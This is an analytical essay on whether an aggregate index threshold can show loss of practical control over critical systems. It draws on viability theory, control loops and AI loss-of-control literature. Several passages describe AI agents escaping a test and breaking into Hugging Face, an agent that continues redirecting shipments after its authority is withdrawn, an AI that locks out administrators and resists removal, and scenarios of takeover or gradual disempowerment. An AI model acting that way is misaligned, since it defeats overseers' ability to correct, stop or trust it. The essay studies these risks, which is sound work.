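# Can a single index threshold show that people have lost practical control of critical systems?

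## The question and the terms it needs

A forecast that people will lose control of a power grid in about 2040 is different from a forecast that the grid will collapse in 2040. For comparison, a car that enters an icy bend too fast stops responding to the wheel and brakes a second or two before it reaches the ditch. During that time the car is undamaged and the driver is still legally in charge of it, but she can't change where it goes. The car may also miss the ditch and stop on the verge, in which case she has lost control without crashing.

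People who run or study much larger systems, from electricity grids and banks to advanced artificial intelligence, would like to detect that interval before a crash happens, or even if none does. They could combine many measurements into a single index, mark a danger line on its scale, and treat crossing the line as a sign that people have lost control. Nurses do something similar when they add up points for a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure and call a doctor if the total exceeds a set limit. It is doubtful, though, that an index crossing its danger line shows a loss of control.

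### Control and collapse

*Practical control* is the ability of accountable people to direct, correct or stop a system in time to change what happens, whatever their formal authority. Accountable people are those who answer to somebody for how the system behaves, such as grid operators, central bankers, military commanders and ministers. A shutdown order that takes an hour to carry out gives nobody control over a failure that takes ten seconds. A minister who may legally switch off a system has formal authority over it, but she lacks practical control if her hospitals can no longer work without it. Practical control doesn't require people to watch every operation. A pilot flying on autopilot has it as long as she can take over and the aircraft then goes where she steers it.

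*Critical systems* are systems whose failure would cause large-scale harm. They include power, finance, communications, food supply, weapons and the AI that runs parts of them. A *collapse event* is a failure that everyone can see and that can be dated, such as a blackout, crash, war or breakdown.

The phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning among people who work on AI. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and a loose reading would include a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report searching for a definition that officials could use, first in the AI literature and then in defence, aviation and nuclear power. They found none, so they relied instead on two texts that had gone through wide consultation.

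One of these is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its wording as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is close to practical control, although it concerns a single model and includes no time limit. The other is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. Its 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible".

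The Report's wording is much stricter. Grid operators whose screens freeze for ten minutes lose practical control and get it back when somebody restarts the computers. That would hardly count under either edition of the Report. Anyone who builds an index of lost control has to decide whether to include temporary losses like this one or only permanent ones, because the two need different measurements.

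### The limit in the world and the line on the scale

The *control boundary* is the limit past which no available action would restore control or prevent the failure. A system reaches its point of no return when it crosses that boundary, possibly long before anything visibly fails. For the car, the boundary is some combination of speed, grip and curve, and it exists whether or not anyone has measured it.

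An *aggregate index* is one number computed from several measurements, and an *index threshold* is the value its makers choose as the danger line. The online model Apocalypse Clock, for example, combines 23 global threats into a score out of 100 and labels scores of 70 or more "critical mass". A 50 km/h sign before a bend also marks a danger line, though for a single measurement. The limit may be right for most winters, too high on a night of black ice, or so low that drivers learn to ignore it. In each case, the sign doesn't determine whether the tyres grip. The question is whether an index threshold tracks the control boundary.

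Environmental scientists make the same distinction with the terms reversed. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) use "threshold" for a limit that exists in nature whatever people prefer, and "boundary" for a value that people set at what they consider a safe distance from that limit. The phrase "control variable" can also mislead, because in the glossary of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) it means only a quantity that scientists measure, such as carbon dioxide in the air, and does not imply that anyone is in control.

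Rockström and colleagues accept that where a boundary is set depends partly on how much risk the world is willing to take. For carbon dioxide, they placed the zone of uncertainty between 350 and 550 parts per million and set the boundary at 350, the cautious end. A group more willing to take risks could have used the same science to set it at 450. An article in Dialogue Earth more bluntly calls the violation of such a boundary "a subjective judgment by humanity".

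A real limit can also move while the threshold set for it stays fixed. Rockström and colleagues set each of their boundary values on the assumption that humanity had crossed none of the others, yet in the same paper they estimated that it had already crossed three. They expected crossing one boundary to shift the safe level for the rest. The control boundary of a human-made system probably moves more. People move it outwards when they train operators and maintain a manual backup, and it gradually moves back when they neglect both.

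There may be no sharp limit. The 2009 paper sets a line for cropland, at 15% of the planet's ice-free land, despite no known planet-wide threshold for land use. The reason given is that a steady decline could trigger damage elsewhere or add up to a global problem. *Signals in the Noise* describes a similar split over AI. The older literature treated loss of control as a yes-or-no event, while more recent work allows it to build up through drift and dependency, with no single moment of loss. If control is lost gradually, an index threshold does not correspond to any sharp change, and the date of a crossing marks a point chosen for convenience.

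### Two questions in one

To decide whether an index threshold can show that people have lost control, we need to ask whether losing control is a different event from collapse and whether one number can identify the loss of control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the irreversible collapse of civilisation from the permanent disempowerment of people. Disempowered people might remain numerous and even prosperous while losing any influence over where civilisation goes, and officials could keep their formal authority throughout. A long series of sensible decisions to hand work over to machines might lead there without any disaster. Conversely, a catastrophe can leave survivors who are able to rebuild and govern themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that extinction or catastrophe does not always follow even where regaining control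 is impossible.

These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has observed the permanent disempowerment of humanity. But possibility is enough to support the distinction, and the car on the verge already illustrates it on a small scale. If we accept the distinction, a good record of anticipating collapses is not enough reason to trust an index as a gauge of control. Its makers would have to show separately that it responds to what people can still do about the system.

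Whether one number can do the job is harder. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem for AI as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. G is C_AI minus C_control. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating this formula as an index that only lacks data. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and subtraction requires both in the same units. Even with shared units, a growing gap would not prove that people had lost control, because the safeguards might have margin to spare. A steady gap might also have been unsafe from the start.

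They offer no universal threshold, and for current AI that seems right. The objection has less force where people already have common units. A grid operator can state both demand and reserve generating capacity in megawatts, and the difference between them has a definite meaning. How much a single number can show therefore depends a good deal on the system.

### What a crossing could establish

Suppose the units exist and the index crosses its threshold. Saying that the crossing "identifies" a loss of control could mean that it defines the loss, detects one that has already happened, or predicts one to come. These three claims need different evidence.

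An index threshold can define lost control in the way that a legal alcohol limit defines a driving offence. In many countries, a driver above the limit commits an offence however well she drives. If crossing the threshold counts as losing control by definition, it cannot be a mistaken sign of lost control, but the definition still needs a justification. There must be reasons to think that accountable people really cannot direct, correct or stop the system once the index is above the line, and those who will have to act on the definition must agree on it. The fruitless search by Stix and colleagues suggests that agreement is some way off. Without this justification, the people who set the threshold could restore control over a country's banks, by their own definition, just by moving the line.

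Detection means showing that control has already been lost, much as a dashboard stability lamp flashes when the wheels are already slipping. Evidence that an index can do this has to come from outside the index. Someone has to test whether people still have control, perhaps by running a shutdown drill, switching to manual operation or trying to reverse a decision, and has to do so both above and below the threshold. The useful figures are how often control is intact above the threshold and how often it is missing below it.

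A failed drill shows that control is absent today, not that it is gone for good. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapse, where failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Detecting that a system has crossed its control boundary therefore requires both evidence that nobody can steer it now and an explanation of why every remaining remedy would fail.

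A threshold used for prediction has to give a warning before control is lost, much as the snowflake symbol in many cars lights up when the outside air is a few degrees above freezing, before the driver has met any ice. It needs a track record. To build one, the makers of the index have to fix the threshold and the period it covers in advance, then count the crossings that were followed by a loss, the crossings that were not, and the losses that came without a crossing. They also need enough *lead time*, the interval between a warning and the loss or failure it warns of, for somebody to do something useful.

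A *false alarm* is a threshold crossing that is not followed by the loss or failure it was meant to signal. Counting false alarms requires knowing what the threshold was meant to signal and setting an end date, because without one a defender of the index can reply that the loss is still coming. The Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment of the planetary boundaries, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine. The fact that civilisation has not collapsed does not make these crossings false alarms, because the assessment describes the boundaries as guardrails. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) explains that crossing one does not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe, but raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible change. A warning of higher risk is harder to refute than a warning of a definite loss, but less useful for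 deciding whether control has already been lost.

### Why not wait for the collapse?

People can recognize a blackout without an index, but waiting for a system to fail means learning too late to help. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for planning around the day when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so, which might fall years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch. If people lose control without any collapse, waiting for a failure will never reveal the loss.

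One advantage of waiting for a collapse is that people can observe it and date it. Two engineers can agree on the minute the power failed even if they disagree about much else.

That merit shrinks as the system grows. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity. A historian still has to decide what counts as rapid and what counts as significant. According to an article from University College Cork, complexity may be the wrong thing to look at, since a more complex society does not always meet its people's basic needs better. Scholars also still disagree, according to the article, over whether the classic Maya period ended in a "collapse" between 900 and 1000 CE, and those who use the word date the start in key regions to around 800.

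The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2018) reported on a proposed systematic process for identifying collapse in systems that join people and nature. Its opening example was the flying insects in Germany's protected areas, whose total mass had fallen by 77% over nearly three decades, a decline that nobody can date to a single day.

So the dated cases available for testing a warning come mainly from smaller, more sudden failures, such as blackouts and bank runs. These cases record when systems failed. A matching list of when people lost control of those systems would be much harder to compile, because somebody would have had to try the controls at the time and write down that they no longer worked.

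## What it means to lose practical control of a system

Whether people have lost practical control of a system depends on which people, what they are trying to achieve and how long they have, so anyone listing such losses would first have to decide what counts as one. Suppose the dosing pump at a town's waterworks sticks one night and puts too much chlorine into the supply. The duty operator can see the reading but can't close the outlet valve, because only the engineer on call has the key. The engineer can keep that water from the town only by cutting off the supply altogether. Neither can do anything useful once the water has reached people's kitchens.

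### Four questions and a deadline

A claim about control needs to specify who should have control, over which system, toward which goal, and how quickly they must be able to act. Accountable people have practical control of a system, with respect to a goal, if they can reliably notice when the system is heading away from that goal, choose a remedy, and make it work before the goal is out of reach. They lose practical control when they can no longer do this.

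The deadline gives a simple test:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

T is the time between the fault and the moment when no remedy would help. At this waterworks, overdosed water takes 40 minutes to reach the first house. Staff test the water every 10 minutes, the operator needs 5 minutes to decide, and the engineer needs 15 to reach the valve and close it. Even if the pump sticks just after a test, the response takes 30 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes to spare.

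Now the water company saves money by testing every half hour. In the worst case, the response takes 30 + 5 + 15 = 50 minutes, and the town drinks the water, even though the company hasn't changed the pump, the valve or anybody's authority. A fault comes on average 15 minutes before the next test, so the average response takes 35 minutes, which is fast enough. But in one fault out of three, the valve closes too late. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, warns against this use of averages. It also argues that no single number of seconds proves control, since checking an administrative recommendation and halting a dangerous industrial command allow very different amounts of time.

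Some faults develop faster than any person can respond. People can still have practical control of a system with such faults if they set limits in advance and a mechanism enforces them. The waterworks could fit a valve that shuts automatically when chlorine exceeds a set level. The operator would then exercise control by choosing that level beforehand, and she would keep control as long as the valve worked and she could change the setting.

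Whether people control a system depends as much on the goal as on the deadline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and the winner of a fair lottery doesn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably. Naming a goal also helps answer an objection the paper reports from the AI literature, that people never had control and so have none to lose. Central bankers, for example, have never been able to dictate what an economy produces, but they can usually keep a short-term interest rate close to a target, and they could lose that ability.

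### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop in which somebody senses what the system is doing, decides what to do, acts, and checks the result before starting again. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat runs the loop by itself. Chin and colleagues count only three steps because they treat checking as part of the next round of sensing, but checking can fail in its own way.

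If sensing fails, the rest of the loop has no information to act on. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to a November article in Hindustan Times. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

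People can fail to choose a suitable response even with perfect readings. A committee may not agree in time, or a rule may allow only responses that suit past problems. Decision-makers also need to understand the system well enough to predict what each remedy will do. An operator who thinks the chlorine gauge is faulty will ignore a correct alarm.

To keep control of a system, a regulator needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. A boiler that keeps a house warm in an ordinary winter loses control of the temperature in a blizzard if it cannot produce enough heat, even when every part works as intended. It would also lose control if its thermostat measured the temperature too rarely to keep up with changes in the weather.

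The Eurasia Review piece gives a hypothetical example of failed checking. The operator of a military logistics system learns that its data are unreliable and withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the change, but a software agent to which the system has delegated part of the job keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The operator has sensed the problem, decided what to do and acted, and she believes she has stopped the redirections. The piece therefore includes the time needed to confirm an intervention in the total response time. A remedy that works the first time takes effect before anyone confirms it, but checking early leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails.

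Safety engineers use this picture in STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. Analysts using its companion technique, STPA, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands go down and which information comes back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the waterworks with half-hourly tests, the command to close the valve comes too late.

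STAMP can therefore explain a loss of control in which no component fails. The analysis is easiest when a system has one clear controller at the top, but many critical systems don't. In a national power grid, for example, control is split among a system operator, private generators, a regulator and a minister.

### Where the definitions disagree

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief's definition of losing control covers any situation where humans can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. The definition contains no number or deadline, though Hindustan Times described it as a "practical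 threshold".

This definition is close to the one in the European Union's Code of Practice, which refers to directing, modifying or shutting down "a model". Referring to an autonomous system instead is useful because a company might shut down a model on its own servers while processes the model started continue elsewhere. Neither definition specifies how reliable control must be. Stix and colleagues point out that, on a broad reading of the Code, a coding assistant that wiped a database after being told to change nothing would already count as a loss of control. They doubt that the drafters meant this, since the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market.

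Their own answer is a scale of outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They describe each by its *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. With a row of falling dominoes, persistence would concern the difficulty of stopping the row halfway, and would ignore the work of standing the fallen ones up again. They then distinguish three grades:

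- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Persistence comes very close to a measure of practical control. But Stix and colleagues found it hard to price separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both measures. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes of their graph, and all 12 lie on a diagonal. The graph has two axes but displays one number, the cost in dollars on a logarithmic scale:

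score = 100 × log(cost) / log($550 trillion)

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a score of 62. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion to count as a national-level event, and adjusted that figure for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the same assessment used $100 million, which would have put the line at about 55. Any line below 71 would have sorted the 12 scenarios the same way, because the least costly of them costs about $30 billion and scores 71.

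They say that their boundaries aren't exact and that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, and they leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain. Ranking by damage is reasonable for officials deciding which threats deserve attention first. But it is a seriously flawed gauge of control, because an AI agent that nobody can stop for a month but that does little harm gets a low score.

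Chin and colleagues disagree with all these definitions about what people stand to lose control of. Most of the literature concerns control over AI, but Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they want, such as food, fair courts or reliable services. On this view, AI can cause people to lose control even if nobody loses control of an AI system. For example, if litigants flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may lose the ability to establish the facts even if each program does exactly what its user asked.

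That is a gain, since people care about AI systems mostly for their effects on everything else. It also makes the concept very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for losing control in their sense has long existed, and an index of it would have to cover almost anything anyone wants. Practical control of critical systems is narrower because it concerns particular systems and the goals of the people responsible for them.

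### Hard cases

Suppose a country's banks run all their payments through one automated system with a working stop button. Pressing the button would halt wages, card payments and food deliveries, and would cost £2 billion a day. The system then starts to misdirect £50 million a day, and ministers leave it on even though the engineers can't correct the fault while it runs.

If stopping a system costs £2 billion a day, ministers still have control over any fault that does more damage than that, because they would press the stop button. They have no effective remedy for smaller faults. As more of the economy comes to depend on the system, stopping it costs more, so ministers end up living with faults they would once have stopped, even though the button still works.

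Leaving the system on is a decision, but the ministers can make it without being in full control. They have kept control over one goal, preventing a catastrophe, and lost it over another, getting payments to the right accounts, because neither of their options achieves the second. A driver who doesn't pull over for a rattle is still in control of the car because he can get the rattle fixed tomorrow. To regain control, the ministers would need a way to stop the system that does less harm. The Eurasia Review piece recommends that military operators practise carrying on essential work without the AI, so that they can withdraw its authority without halting that work.

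Authority that nobody ever uses is harder to judge. A regulator may have had the legal power to close a large bank for thirty years and never have closed one. Perhaps no bank has needed closing, or perhaps the regulator would never dare. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do). Their example is a heating system that has enough power for the coldest day but whose settings never let it run at full power. Only effective variety gives control, and we can't tell from thirty years without a closure whether the regulator has it.

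In the Eurasia Review piece, evidence that people could not contain a system's actions in time establishes a failure of control, while missing or unreliable evidence leaves control *unverified*. It recommends responding to unverified control by reducing the system's permissions until someone can show that the limits work. That seems right for weapons. A gauge of control would need to report unverified cases separately, because counting them as safe could hide a loss of control, and counting them as losses would claim more than the evidence shows.

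People can also lose control of one part of a system and keep control of the whole. A delivery driver who skids into a hedge has lost control of her van, but the company can send another and still deliver the parcels. Chin and colleagues handle such cases with a hierarchy of goals, in which a loss at a lower level need not spread upwards. Operational goals, such as keeping a van on the road, serve tactical goals, which serve strategic ones. The ideals at the top explain why anyone wants the rest.

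People can lose control of a system's most important outcome while still controlling many of its parts, as happened on the *Titanic*. After the ship hit an iceberg at 11:40 pm on 14 April 1912, the officers could still give orders and launch lifeboats, the wireless operators could still call for help, and the engineers kept the lights on almost to the end. Their work saved hundreds of lives, but they could not keep the ship afloat, and it sank at 2:20 am. A survey of working equipment at midnight would have given a good score even though the crew could no longer save the ship.

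When control of a system passes from one group to another, whether it has been lost depends on whose control is meant. After an election, the defeated ministers lose control of the army to successors who also answer to the voters. If officers seize the army in a coup, it may follow orders as well as before, but accountable people have lost practical control of it. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition concerns AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", so it doesn't cover an AI system under a thief's control. The UN panel's wording, which mentions only "humans", has the same gap. This is a bad omission for critical systems, because a hostile group that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a faulty computer.

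In the last case, people lose control and then recover it. The International AI Safety Report's strict wording largely excludes this case, but the Code of Practice does not require the loss to be permanent, and neither does the grade that Stix and colleagues call Bounded loss of control. In one of their scenarios for that grade, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. The administrators eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

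*Practical control* treats a temporary loss of control as a real loss with a beginning and an end. If the engineer at the waterworks closes the valve after 50 minutes, she stops the flow, but ten minutes' worth of bad water has already passed the first house. A record of the episode should include how long the loss lasted, what happened in the meantime, and evidence that control came back. Restarting a computer shows only that it runs, so somebody still has to test whether it responds to commands.

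### Is it a matter of degree?

In most of these cases, people have lost some control and kept some. Chin and colleagues conclude that control can be partial, and Stix and colleagues warn that its loss may happen so gradually that the moment is hard to identify. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has asked when somebody should have known that OpenAI's agents had got out of their test, and Hindustan Times found that nobody seemed to have an answer.

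Control is a matter of degree, if only because reliability is. With half-hourly tests, staff at the waterworks catch two faults out of three in time. They have control if the town requires them to catch half, but not if it requires 95%. The right standard depends on how much risk the town will accept, which chemistry and engineering cannot settle. Any line between having control and lacking it is therefore partly a convention.

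A quantity can change gradually and still have a sharp limit. The *Titanic* could float with its first four watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five. The ship's designer, Thomas Andrews, was on board and could work out that it would sink while the decks were still nearly level. Similarly, a response time can have any value, but at the waterworks a response within 39 minutes protects the first house and one that takes 41 minutes doesn't. That limit depends on people's choice to protect the house and on the length and flow of the pipe.

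Once the four questions have answers, there can be a sharp limit that nobody can move by redefining it. The reply works best for one goal and one kind of fault, but operators of a national grid have to balance supply and demand every second, reconnect customers after storms, keep intruders out and restart the whole network after a total blackout. They could lose the ability to restart the network, perhaps because the engineers who knew how have retired, years before they lose the ability to balance supply and demand on an ordinary day. Each loss might have a definite date, but somebody would still have to decide which one counts as losing control of the grid.

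## The point of no return and the date of failure

A driver is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, when she sees a fallen tree across the road 90 metres ahead. She takes a second to react, and the car covers 30 metres in that time. Her brakes take 6 metres per second off her speed every second, so stopping takes a further

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

She needs 105 metres in all to stop and has only 90. Braking could have saved her only if she had begun to react half a second earlier, when the tree was 105 metres away. She hits it a little under 4 seconds after seeing it. The point of no return therefore comes more than 4 seconds before the failure.

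On a wet road, her brakes might slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second, and she would need 180 metres to stop. Because the control boundary depends on the means of control, the point of no return would come 2.5 seconds sooner, even though the speed, the driver and the tree are the same.

She should still brake. On the dry road, braking cuts her speed at impact from 30 metres per second to about 13, which leaves about a fifth of the kinetic energy. She can no longer prevent the crash, but she still has some control over how severe it is.

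### States that people can still save

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, gives this idea a general form. It starts with a set K of acceptable states, such as every combination of speed and distance at which the car hasn't hit the tree. The *viability kernel* is the part of K that people can still save:

Viab(K) = all states in K from which some available course of action keeps the system in K for ever

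With dry brakes and a one-second reaction time, the car is in the kernel as long as it is at least v + v²/12 from the tree. It passes the point of no return when it leaves the kernel and fails when it leaves K. Between those two moments, it is undamaged but certain to crash.

In the basic theory, a system outside the kernel always fails within a finite time, whatever anyone does. *The method of characteristics revisited* adds that for any closed and bounded set of states outside the kernel, there is a single time limit by which every path starting in that set has failed, though that limit could be anywhere from seconds to centuries.

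*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a paper on legged machines, gives a way to compute the kernel. The method starts with every state from which some action avoids an immediate fall. It removes any action that leads outside this set, then any state with no actions left, and repeats these steps until there is nothing more to remove. The repetition matters because a runner can trip, get a foot down and still fall two steps later, if no way of placing that foot would have restored her balance.

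A lake can take years to fail. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, describe a committee of farmers and local officials who want to keep both a clear lake and the farms around it. Phosphorus runs off the fields and feeds algae. In the paper's example, the committee will accept a phosphorus concentration P of up to 1.4 micrograms per litre, and the farms need to release an amount L of at least 0.1. With the example's values, the concentration changes at the rate

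dP/dt = −0.7P + L + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

The term −0.7P is the phosphorus the lake loses to sediment and outflow. The last term is the phosphorus the lake recycles, which is tiny in clean water and rises steeply as P approaches 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the farmers can cut their phosphorus to 0.1 overnight. The point of no return is then a concentration of about 1.09. A lake below that level recovers after the cut, but in a lake above it, recycling outpaces the losses and the concentration still climbs past 1.4. A lake at 1.2 is still clear and within the committee's limit, but the committee can't keep it that way. Alvarez and colleagues let the farmers change their input only gradually, so a heavily polluted lake passes its point of no return even earlier.

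The kernel doesn't depend on what people know. When the tree was 110 metres away, braking would have saved the driver, but she couldn't see the tree and had no reason to brake. She could see only 90 metres of road, so the fastest she could drive and still stop in time was about 27 metres per second. At 30, she had already lost practical control over anything hidden beyond that distance, because practical control includes noticing a problem in time. She could have regained it by slowing down, but if the road had been clear, she would never have known she had lost it.

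### Dating the loss for AI and the climate

Kokotajlo applies the same distinction to AI when he advises people on their careers. Work that takes ten years to produce results is no use if the chance to reduce the risk disappears in five. He gives three examples of how that could happen before any AI system holds political power. A superhuman system might still be confined to its developer's computers while nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to release their own. Less capable systems might earn so much money that nobody could get political support for slowing down. Or AI persuasion tools might make public debate so tribal that no government would take the danger seriously.

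Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, divide the loss into stages. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if people could not stop or reverse the change. They then distinguish three events by what people can still do afterwards:

- After the deployment of a *transformative* AI, a change on that scale will happen, but people may be able to stop or reverse it.
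- After the deployment of a *prepotent* AI, they can't stop or reverse the change, though they may be able to influence its direction.
- After the deployment of a *misaligned prepotent* AI, they can no longer prevent human extinction.

If these events happen at different times, they must happen in that order. A system can also become prepotent after years of ordinary use. Critch and Krueger count that moment as a deployment too, even though nobody has released anything new, because humanity loses control from then on.

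The two accounts differ over whose abilities count. Critch and Krueger call a change unstoppable only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed. In Kokotajlo's examples, much of the trouble is that people don't agree, so his point of no return could come years before theirs in the same world. Practical control is closer to Kokotajlo's version, because ministers and regulators have to act amid disagreement. But he asks what people who work to reduce AI risk can achieve, and a government might still be able to act after those people had lost all hope of persuading it.

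For institutions that hand decisions to AI, Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a *reversibility threshold*. Before it, an institution can rebuild the expertise it has lost by ordinary means. Past it, rebuilding would cost so much more than relying on AI that no institution would choose to do it. In Sahoo's model, human capacity C shrinks every year:

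C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and leaves its experts idle loses 17% of its capacity a year, which halves it in under four years. Sahoo's simulations reach the threshold after about 18 years, or 25 with standard safeguards such as a formal channel for contesting decisions.

Those dates deserve little weight, because Sahoo took the rates largely from research on outsourcing and skill loss, not from governments that had handed their decisions to AI. The equation also has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise, whether it is above or below the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on a separate argument that institutions would find recovery too expensive. That argument is plausible, but it is about what institutions would be willing to pay for, not whether recovery is possible.

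Climate scientists have gone further in putting a date on the loss. Van Zalinge, Feng and Dijkstra (2016) knew of no good quantitative measure of when it becomes too late to cut emissions, so they built one on a version of viability theory that includes chance. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by 2 percentage points a year. On that calculation, people could lose the target 65 years before temperature measurements in 2100 could confirm that they had missed it. The date comes from a 2018 model with simplified emissions and isn't a current forecast.

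### When loss and collapse come apart

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) include scenarios in which, as with the car and the tree, a loss of control is followed by a collapse. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. Extinction might follow at once, or much later, through an unlucky event or after the AI gained some new ability, so knowing the date of the takeover would not be enough to predict the date of extinction.

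The same paper describes people losing control without a collapse. In its most hopeful scenario, "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human flourishing perfectly, and people become enormously rich in an economy they no longer run.

This is consistent with viability theory, in which every system outside the kernel eventually fails, because failure there means only leaving the set K, and K can be defined in different ways. People in the cornucopia scenario may never leave K if it contains every future in which humanity survives, but they have already left it if it contains only futures in which they can still change course.

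People who have lost control can also avoid failure through luck. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses a stricter kernel, in which a single strategy must keep an epidemic within set limits in every scenario on a list. Outside this kernel, no strategy is sure to work, but health officials may get a mild season. Adding harsher scenarios to the list can shrink the kernel and make the point of no return earlier, even if the disease hasn't changed.

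Sahoo takes the term *gradual disempowerment* from a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It would be a slow loss of practical control without a collapse, and people would keep their formal authority. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux explains how he and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled such a process. They added AI members to human decision-making groups and tracked who belonged to the *decisive coalitions*, the sets of members able to settle a question.

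On a board of five that decides by majority, three people can still outvote AI systems that fill the other two seats. If an AI system then replaces one of the three, no majority is possible without an AI vote. The board might reach that point through three separate and quite sensible appointments. So people can lose control at a definite moment in a gradual process, even if nobody notices at the time.

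Counting seats would miss *agenda control*, which Boudreaux considers the subtlest route. Here AI systems have no vote but choose which options people see, and people never learn about the options the systems left out. He argues that the loss might then be permanent because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

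Years without a failure could even make matters worse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, finds that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. Occasional breakdowns force users to practise working without the system, and their skills decay without that practice.

All this is modelling and argument, and no society has yet gone through it. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegating a decision doesn't show that people have lost control of it, because they may keep the right to overrule the AI, a way to replace it and institutions able to revise the arrangement. This caution also applies to systems already in use.

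People can also suffer a collapse without losing control first. Critch and Krueger mention a humanity that could prevent its own extinction at every stage but doesn't. A more ordinary case is a government that has the money to pay its creditors but decides to default. An accurate gauge of control would give no warning of that default, because no control was lost. Examples from physical systems are rarely this clear. A driver who sees a tree from 300 metres and keeps looking at her phone has plenty of time to stop, but she still passes the 105-metre mark before she crashes.

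Finally, a system can exceed a threshold and recover. The lake in the committee's example can absorb a steady phosphorus input of up to about 0.44. Suppose the lake starts out clean and the farmers raise the input to 0.6. If the model's unit of time is a year, the concentration will reach the point of no return, 1.09, in about three and a half years. If the farmers cut the input to 0.1 after three years, the lake will recover. If they wait four years, the concentration will be about 1.3 when they make the cut. That is still within the committee's limit, but the concentration will keep rising and pass the limit about a year later.

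The farmers exceeded the same threshold by the same amount in both cases. The outcome depended on how long they stayed above it and how quickly the lake responded. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) formalizes this with the *capture basin* of a target, the set of states from which people can still reach that target in a finite time. A system may be over its index threshold and still be in the capture basin of the safe states.

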